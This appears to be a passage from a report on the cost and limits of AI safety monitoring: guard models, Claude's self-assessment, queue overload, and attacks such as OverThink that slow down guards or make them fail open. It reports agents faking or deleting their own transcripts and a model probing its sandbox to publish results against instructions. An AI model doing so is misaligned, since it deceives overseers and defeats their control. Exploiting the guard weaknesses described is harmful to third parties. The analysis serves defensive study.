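OpenAI later extended this kind of monitoring to customers. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check the reasoning and actions of Astra-class models in production and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorized. Users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. The system card for GPT-6 Astra says that OpenAI monitors all tool use in its external deployment, "with significant compute cost". The 20% estimate predates that release, so the overhead on customers' tasks could be quite different.

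### A safety reasoner behind small classifiers

OpenAI had published a similar figure a year earlier for another system. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a guard model that anyone can download, with 120 billion or 20 billion parameters. The model reads a policy together with the content to judge, and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A developer can change the rules by editing the policy, without collecting thousands of new examples and retraining a classifier.

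The model is an open version of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. In some launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute. If that total includes the reasoning itself, the overhead on everything else was 16/84, or 19%. This is close to the 20% for monitoring, but it is a peak figure. OpenAI often starts a new product with strict policies and a lot of checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns the real risks.

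The reasoner takes too much time and compute for OpenAI to run it on everything. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers first pick out content on the topic, missing very little of it, and the reasoner then examines what they flag. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than a model that reasons directly from the policy.

A bigger reasoner doesn't necessarily help either. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives F1 scores on two public test sets.

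| Model | OpenAI moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 79.8% | 81.0% |

On these tests, the larger model did no better than the smaller one, despite having six times as many parameters. OpenAI's internal evaluation is harder because it requires a correct verdict under several policies at once. For simple moderation, though, an operator could save compute by using the smaller model.

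In some products, OpenAI shows the answer first and runs Safety Reasoner in the background, so the user sees no delay and OpenAI can still step in. For image generation and for Sora 2, its video model, Safety Reasoner blocks unsafe output while the model is still generating it. Users already expect to wait for an image or a video, so they probably accept the extra delay more easily there than in chat.

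### Claude assesses its own conversation

All of these monitors except probes have to read the session again. Anthropic found a way for a large model to judge a conversation without rereading it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction that the server adds after each of Claude's replies, asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. The user doesn't see this exchange, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation.

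When Claude has just replied, the conversation is still in the KV cache, so the server only has to process the new instruction and generate the assessment. According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the assessment takes about 10 output tokens and adds less than 2% to the compute. These figures are roughly consistent, since 10 tokens is 2% of a typical 500-token answer. A sentence of explanation needs more than 10 tokens, so Claude presumably writes very little about harmless conversations.

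Caching can make self-assessment by a large model cheaper than a check by a separate guard model. At Claude Opus 5.5's list prices, self-assessment costs roughly 0.44 cents for a 20,000-token conversation, a 50-token instruction and a 10-token assessment, and nearly all of that is for the cached text. A guard model at a tenth of those prices would cost roughly 0.8 cents if it read the conversation from scratch. The difference shrinks or reverses if the guard model keeps its own cache from earlier turns.

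The instruction can be short because Claude learned the rules in training. A more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments, and Anthropic trained Claude to produce similar ones. The training counted only errors in the assessment, so that Claude wouldn't learn to imitate the harmful conversations. A second phase used reinforcement learning to reward correct flags, categories and priorities.

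At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier (a model with a detailed prompt) labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of high-priority conversations. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they don't account for harm that both missed.

At these rates, if one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, 93% of flags are wrong. Anthropic can tolerate this because it doesn't act on single flags. Ifeng (凤凰网) reports that a nightly process groups flags by organization and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team.

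Grouping helps a lot when errors are independent. If an account has 20 harmless conversations in a day, the chance of three or more flags is about 1 in 1,000, while 20 harmful conversations would produce about 16 flags. In practice, the errors on one account will often be related. For example, a security researcher may have the same suspicious-looking but legitimate conversation every day. A large customer will also collect many false flags through volume alone, so the process has to consider rates and priorities as well as counts.

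Comparing conversations also requires storing them. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that examined Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic is moving toward retaining data from its most capable models for 30 days to detect campaigns spread across many requests. Customers lose some privacy that they would keep if each message were deleted after it was checked.

### Can a misled model judge the conversation that misled it?

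O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that if an attacker has persuaded Claude to help, the same model, with the same conversation in its context, has to recognize that the help was harmful. A separate guard model may understand less, but the attacker hasn't spent the last 50 messages persuading it to play a character or believe a cover story.

Anthropic has some evidence that Claude judges harm in general and doesn't just match examples from training. In a test with models of four sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a false positive rate of 1%. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, Claude caught almost as many of those cases as before. These results are encouraging about new kinds of misuse, but they are little evidence about O'Shei's case, in which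 Claude would normally recognize the harm but an attacker has talked it out of doing so. Claude can presumably flag a conversation easily after refusing it, so if the 78% includes many refusals, the rate among successful attacks could be well below 78%.

凤凰网 reports that self-assessment, when tested as a blocking check, reduced attackers' success only from 79% to 54%, so roughly two thirds of the attacks that had worked before still worked. The article attributes this to feedback, because attackers who are blocked learn at once which message went too far and can rephrase it until something passes. Checking afterwards has the advantage that a silent flag doesn't give them this feedback. The feedback may explain much of the weak result, but an attacker who happens to find wording that also passes the assessment would get past a silent check too.

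Self-assessment has found misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. It flagged more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September it helped expose a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. These cases show that the method is useful, but it could have found them without being very reliable. A check that caught only 1% of 100,000 violations would still have raised 1,000 flags on the same account.

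The objection matters most when one conversation is enough to do serious damage, as with instructions for a weapon. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues describe self-assessment as an additional layer. Anthropic's blocking classifiers, which the attacker hasn't been talking to, still check the exchange first. Flags from self-assessment have also helped Anthropic improve those classifiers.

OpenAI's monitors are separate from the agents they watch, but they depend partly on what the agents write. Henry cites METR's finding that the agents in the Hugging Face incident researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful fakes, all small, and METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Probes help because an agent can't edit its activations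 the way it edits a log file, but an attack the probes miss may never reach an investigator.

### What an agent can do in 30 minutes

Tool calls are a reasonable unit for measuring the damage an agent could do before somebody stops it. The agent in the StepGuard test spent about 7.7 seconds per call without checks, and a faster agent might need 2 seconds. The last column shows how much an agent could write if it made no calls and produced 100 tokens a second.

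| Time after the monitor surfaces the activity | Calls at 7.7 s each | Calls at 2 s each | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds (immediate decision to stop) | 5 | 18 | 3,500 |
| 30 minutes (alert) | 234 | 900 | 180,000 |
| 60 minutes 35 seconds (staff decide to pause) | 472 | 1,818 | 363,500 |

In the last case, a hundred agents working together could make 47,000 calls even at the slower speed. Nearly all of the delay comes from investigating and deciding, and the shutdown itself accounts for less than 1%.

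Whether an hour is too long depends on the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the irreversible step. In the Hugging Face incident, this was more than a day by OpenAI's account, so a team that needed the full hour would still have had about 23 hours left to act.

The margin was much smaller in an incident with OpenAI's long-running model. The model had instructions to post its results on an AI training benchmark only to Slack, the company's internal chat. It spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox and then posted the results to a public GitHub page. If a monitor had flagged its first attempts and the alert had arrived 30 minutes later, the model would have been halfway through its search. If staff had then taken their full 30 minutes to respond, they would have paused the model at about the time it posted the results.

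OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite the method. The leak only helped some people train a small language model faster. A password or a working cyberattack would have spread the same way, and deleting the original post wouldn't have removed the copies.

Other harms are easier to undo after half an hour. An operator can shut down machines that an agent rented without permission, losing only half an hour's rent. The owner of a stolen access key can revoke it, but can't recover data that somebody has already copied with it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. The impact was minimal, but withdrawing a form that has reached another organization depends on that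 organization's cooperation.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes the same distinction when assessing the company's own models. It treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, and distinguishes monitoring that runs afterwards from interventions that block. After its own agents caused security incidents during testing, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on a single layer of defense. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* lists monitoring that can intervene in real time among the layers the company needed.

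Misuse by customers usually leaves more time to respond. If a scam operation would do equal harm on each of 30 days and a nightly review closes its account after the first day, the review prevents up to 29/30 of the harm. The review doesn't help the first day's victims, and the operators may open another account.

An operator can also let the monitor stop an agent without waiting for people, as OpenAI now does with Astra in production. This removes most of the hour's wait, but every false alarm then interrupts someone's work. If the monitor wrongly stopped one call in 10,000, an agent making a call every 7.7 seconds would be stopped about once every 21 hours. OpenAI warns users that this can happen, particularly to long-running agents, whose users are also the least likely to be there to restart them.

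## Overload and attacks that exhaust the checking budget

A monitor can stop an agent in time only if it has the capacity to check each action on arrival. Most of the latency and compute figures so far are averages for systems with spare hardware. When that hardware gets busy, actions wait to be checked, and the wait can grow much faster than the number of actions.

### How waiting grows with load

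The simplest model of a queue gives the average time from a case's arrival to its verdict:

mean time = service time / (1 − utilization)

Service time is how long the check itself takes, and utilization is the share of time the server is busy. The formula assumes that one server handles cases one at a time in order of arrival, and that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate. It also assumes that service times follow an exponential distribution, with many short checks and a few long ones.

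Suppose the second stage of a cascade takes 1 second per check and is busy 45% of the time. The mean time, including waiting, is 1/0.55, or 1.8 seconds. Then a chemical accident makes the news, many people ask about it, and the escalation rate doubles. Total traffic hasn't changed, but utilization rises to 90% and the mean time to 10 seconds. In this model p99 is 4.6 times the mean, so it rises from 8 seconds to 46.

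Average compute is a weak warning sign of this. In the earlier cascade, which escalated 2% of outputs, doubling the escalation rate to 4% raises average compute only from 2 to 3 units per output.

Large operators are better protected because many servers can share one queue. With ten servers at the same two loads, the mean time rises only from 1.0 to 1.7 seconds. But sharing a queue doesn't help once work arrives faster than the servers can finish it. If the load is 10% above capacity, the wait for a new case grows by 6 seconds every minute until traffic falls or the operator skips some checks.

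### When a check runs out of time

An operator therefore needs a time limit and a rule for whether to release or block cases that exceed it. The rule matters especially in the second stage of a cascade, where harmful cases are more common than in overall traffic because the first stage has flagged every case. In the earlier example where 8% of flags were correct, releasing 100 timed-out cases would let through 8 harmful ones, while blocking them all would stop 92 harmless ones.

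Letting the output through unchecked is called failing open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, as of October 2024, Azure OpenAI completed a request without filtering if the filter was down or too slow. The response included an error message, but an application could withhold the text only if its developer had written code to check for that message. Otherwise, harmful text could reach readers, who might be hurt by it or use it to hurt others. MuleSoft's *Azure Content Safety Policy* describes a gateway that calls a Microsoft safety service and lets the operator choose whether to fail open. If failing open is disabled, a failed safety call produces an error instead of an answer.

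Blocking, or failing closed, protects third parties but disadvantages the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code denies an action if the server's check times out or returns no verdict. OpenAI advises developers to fail closed when review is unavailable.

Keeping the case in the queue only delays the user, so it works better for after-the-fact checks and long agent tasks than for chat. OpenAI tells some API and Codex users that their request needs additional safety checks, which can take extra time. These users can wait or retry with a faster model that may handle complex requests less well.

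A weaker model can also answer without waiting for a safety check, if the operator is confident that it can't do much harm. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a related rule for GPT-5.3-Codex: classifiers sent high-risk traffic to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. That rule applied to suspicious requests, but operators could also reroute requests this way when a check times out. Legitimate users with difficult tasks, such as security researchers, lose the most.

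The operator can instead use a check that needs less compute, such as the first stage's score alone, but this both lets more attacks through and blocks more harmless requests. If Claude Code's guard model, Claude Sonnet 5, is unavailable, the session's own model usually does the checking, which doesn't necessarily take less compute.

Automatic retries can prolong an overload. Anthropic says Claude Code retries temporary failures up to 10 times, so one request can become 11. Claude Code waits longer before each attempt, which gives the servers time to recover. Anthropic also tracks capacity separately for each model, so a user can often keep working by switching to another one.

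### Attacks that make models write more

An attacker can cause an overload, for example by making a model write far more than the task needs. This works because models write much more slowly than they read.

Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, did this to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The attacker controls only material that the model reads, such as a web page. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens per question without and with the attack, on two sets of factual questions.

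| Model | FreshQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 160 → 7,440 (46×) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 (13×) | 160 → 6,120 (39×) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 (6×) | 220 → 4,450 (20×) |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 150 → 2,940 (20×) |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 (5×) | 140 → 2,870 (20×) |

The larger multiples on SQuAD come mostly from its easier questions, which normally need little reasoning. For o1, the attack added about 7,000 tokens on both datasets. At 100 tokens a second, that is 70 seconds of extra waiting, and at GPT-6 Astra's prices it would cost 35 cents per question. Accuracy changed by only a few points, so users could not tell from the answers that anything was wrong.

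Newer models were no more resistant to the attack. Claude Fable 5 wrote about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, 2.3 times as many as Claude 3.7. In coding agents, the attack multiplied reasoning by 1.1 to 2.8 in Claude Code, about 4 in Codex, and 10 to 13 in OpenCode, an open-source agent running Kimi K2.6. All three agents still produced code that passed its tests.

These attacks target the model that performs the task. Guard models need a different attack because they inspect an unrelated puzzle instead of solving it. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried OverThink on a guard built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the guard's reasoning grew by only 15%. Their own attack made the reasoning 28 times as long. Across eight models used as guards, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, their attack increased reasoning length by 13 to 63 times. None of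 the eight is a current frontier model.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the effect of a time limit. An agent attempted ten shopping tasks on a website while a guard model checked each step.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Guard time per step | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.3 s | 0 |
| Attack, no 30-second limit | 4 of 10 | 35.3 s | 5 |
| Attack, allow after 30 s | 6 of 10 | 22.3 s | 17 |
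| Attack, block after 30 s | 3 of 10 | 57.5 s | 34 |

With only ten tasks, the differences in completion could easily be due to chance. The last row probably counts more than one guard call per step, since its average is 57.5 seconds under a 30-second limit. The timeouts are more informative. When the rule was to allow actions after a timeout, the guard timed out on 10 of the 11 steps in the checkout task, and the agent submitted a payment without review. When the rule was to block them, 34 of 55 actions failed.

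The damage spreads when several agents share a guard. In another test, one check took 731 seconds instead of about 5, and other agents waited 113 to 146 seconds for their turn. That was the worst case. The average slowdown was about 10-fold when the attack came through a tool's output. But rare long checks are enough to clog a queue. For a single server, the average wait before a check starts is

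mean wait = λ × E[S²] / (2(1 − ρ))

where λ is the number of arrivals per second, E[S²] is the average of the squared service time and ρ is the utilization. Squaring gives long checks a very large weight. If every check takes 5 seconds and the guard is busy 45% of the time, the mean wait is 2 seconds. If one check in 1,000 takes 731 seconds instead, utilization rises only to 52%, but the mean wait rises to 52 seconds.

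Zhou and colleagues name Claude Code among the products that rely on this kind of guard, but they didn't test it. Claude Code's guard should be harder to attack this way, because its first stage writes only one token and text on a web page reaches the guard only if Claude copies it into an action. In a shared repository, though, an attacker may be able to edit the project's standing instructions, which the guard reads.

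### Attacks that make harmless requests look harmful

A second kind of attack makes the guard reject legitimate users' requests without slowing it down. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) showed that adding about 30 characters to other people's requests made Llama Guard 3 reject over 97% of them. The same approach worked on fewer than 16% of requests to GPT-4o, whose internals the researchers couldn't inspect. The attacker needs a way to alter the victim's requests, such as breaking into the software that sends them.

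Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, altered ordinary pictures in ways people can't see. An attacker could post these pictures online and wait for others to use them. Four guard models that check images and text together rejected 78% to 84% of harmless requests containing such a picture. The attack requires access to the guard model's weights, which anyone can download for open models. It could also make the guard label a request with a category the attacker chose, such as violence, so a user might face a penalty as well as a refusal.

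In a cascade, false alarms at the first stage use up second-stage capacity. If the first stage normally escalates a share f of traffic and an attacked request escalates with probability a, the attacker can double the escalation rate by controlling a share

f / (a − f)

of all traffic. With a = 0.84 and Anthropic's 5.5%, that is 7% of traffic. With an escalation rate of 0.5%, it is only 0.6%. A more selective first stage saves compute, but if the operator shrinks the second stage to match, a smaller attack can overload it.

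### What the defenses cost

A token limit on the guard restricts how long each check can take, but it has to be close to the guard's normal output length to prevent large slowdowns. One guard in Zhou and colleagues' tests normally wrote about 170 tokens per check and had a limit of 4,096. When the researchers forced it to keep writing past its usual stopping point, it used 18 times its normal total over three checks. A limit of 340 would have kept usage to about twice the normal total, though it would cut off the reasoning on some hard cases.

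A guard that reasons first has no verdict when it reaches the limit, so the operator must again choose whether to let the case through or block it. A guard that writes its label first, like *Protect*, would lose only the explanation, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test label-first guards. They argue that more capable guards are more vulnerable because they follow the planted text more faithfully. Their evidence for this is mixed. In the shopping test, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 slowed down about 7-fold, while the simpler GPT-4o-mini slowed down 28-fold.

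Operators can also filter or paraphrase outside material before a model reads it, but both reduce accuracy. When Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o filter the material, accuracy fell from 60% to 0% in one version of the attack, and the extra reasoning remained. Paraphrasing removed most of the extra reasoning but lowered accuracy to between 40% and 50%. Paraphrasing also requires a model to rewrite all of the material. For a typical FreshQA prompt of about 7,300 tokens, the rewrite would be as long as the reasoning that the attack induced in o1, and the operator would have to run it on harmless requests too.

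Per-user budgets stop one account from taking all the capacity, and they can also interrupt other attacks. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), a limit on requests per IP address cut off multi-step probes in three categories of attack before they produced any symptoms. OpenAI may temporarily revoke an organization's access to some models when suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a threshold. Such restrictions sometimes affect legitimate customers. In a case described in Microsoft Q&A's *AzureOpenAI Error*, Azure temporarily blocked a customer's account after a load test, probably because the test resembled abuse.

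Per-user checking budgets work poorly against pages and pictures that attackers plant to trigger extra checks, because those checks count against the users who happen to open them. When those users run out of budget, the system cuts them off to keep capacity available for everyone else.

Spare capacity is the simplest defense against a moderate surge. In the first example, a second server sharing the queue would cut the mean time at the doubled escalation rate from 10 seconds to 1.3. On normal days, the two servers would be idle more than three quarters of the time. That idle capacity is easy to justify when checking adds about 1% to the main model's compute, as it does with Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers, but less so at OpenAI's 20%. Slowdown attacks use up spare capacity quickly, because an attacker who makes 4% of checks take 28 times as long doubles the total work.

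Caching the guard's instructions doesn't help much either, because it only speeds up input processing, and these attacks make the guard generate more output. An operator can store verdicts and reuse them when the same picture or document comes back, which limits the compute spent on a planted file that many people open. But a stored false alarm blocks the file for every later user, and an attacker can get around the cache by changing each copy slightly.

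An alarm on the escalation rate takes almost no compute. At 1,000 requests a minute and a normal rate of 5.5%, the second stage should receive about 55 cases a minute. An alarm set at 90 would catch a doubling within the first minute 98% of the time and would go off by chance two or three times a year. Real traffic varies with the news and the time of day, so the threshold would have to be higher or change by the hour. Slowdown attacks can leave the escalation rate unchanged, so the operator needs a second alarm on the number of tokens the guard generates per verdict.
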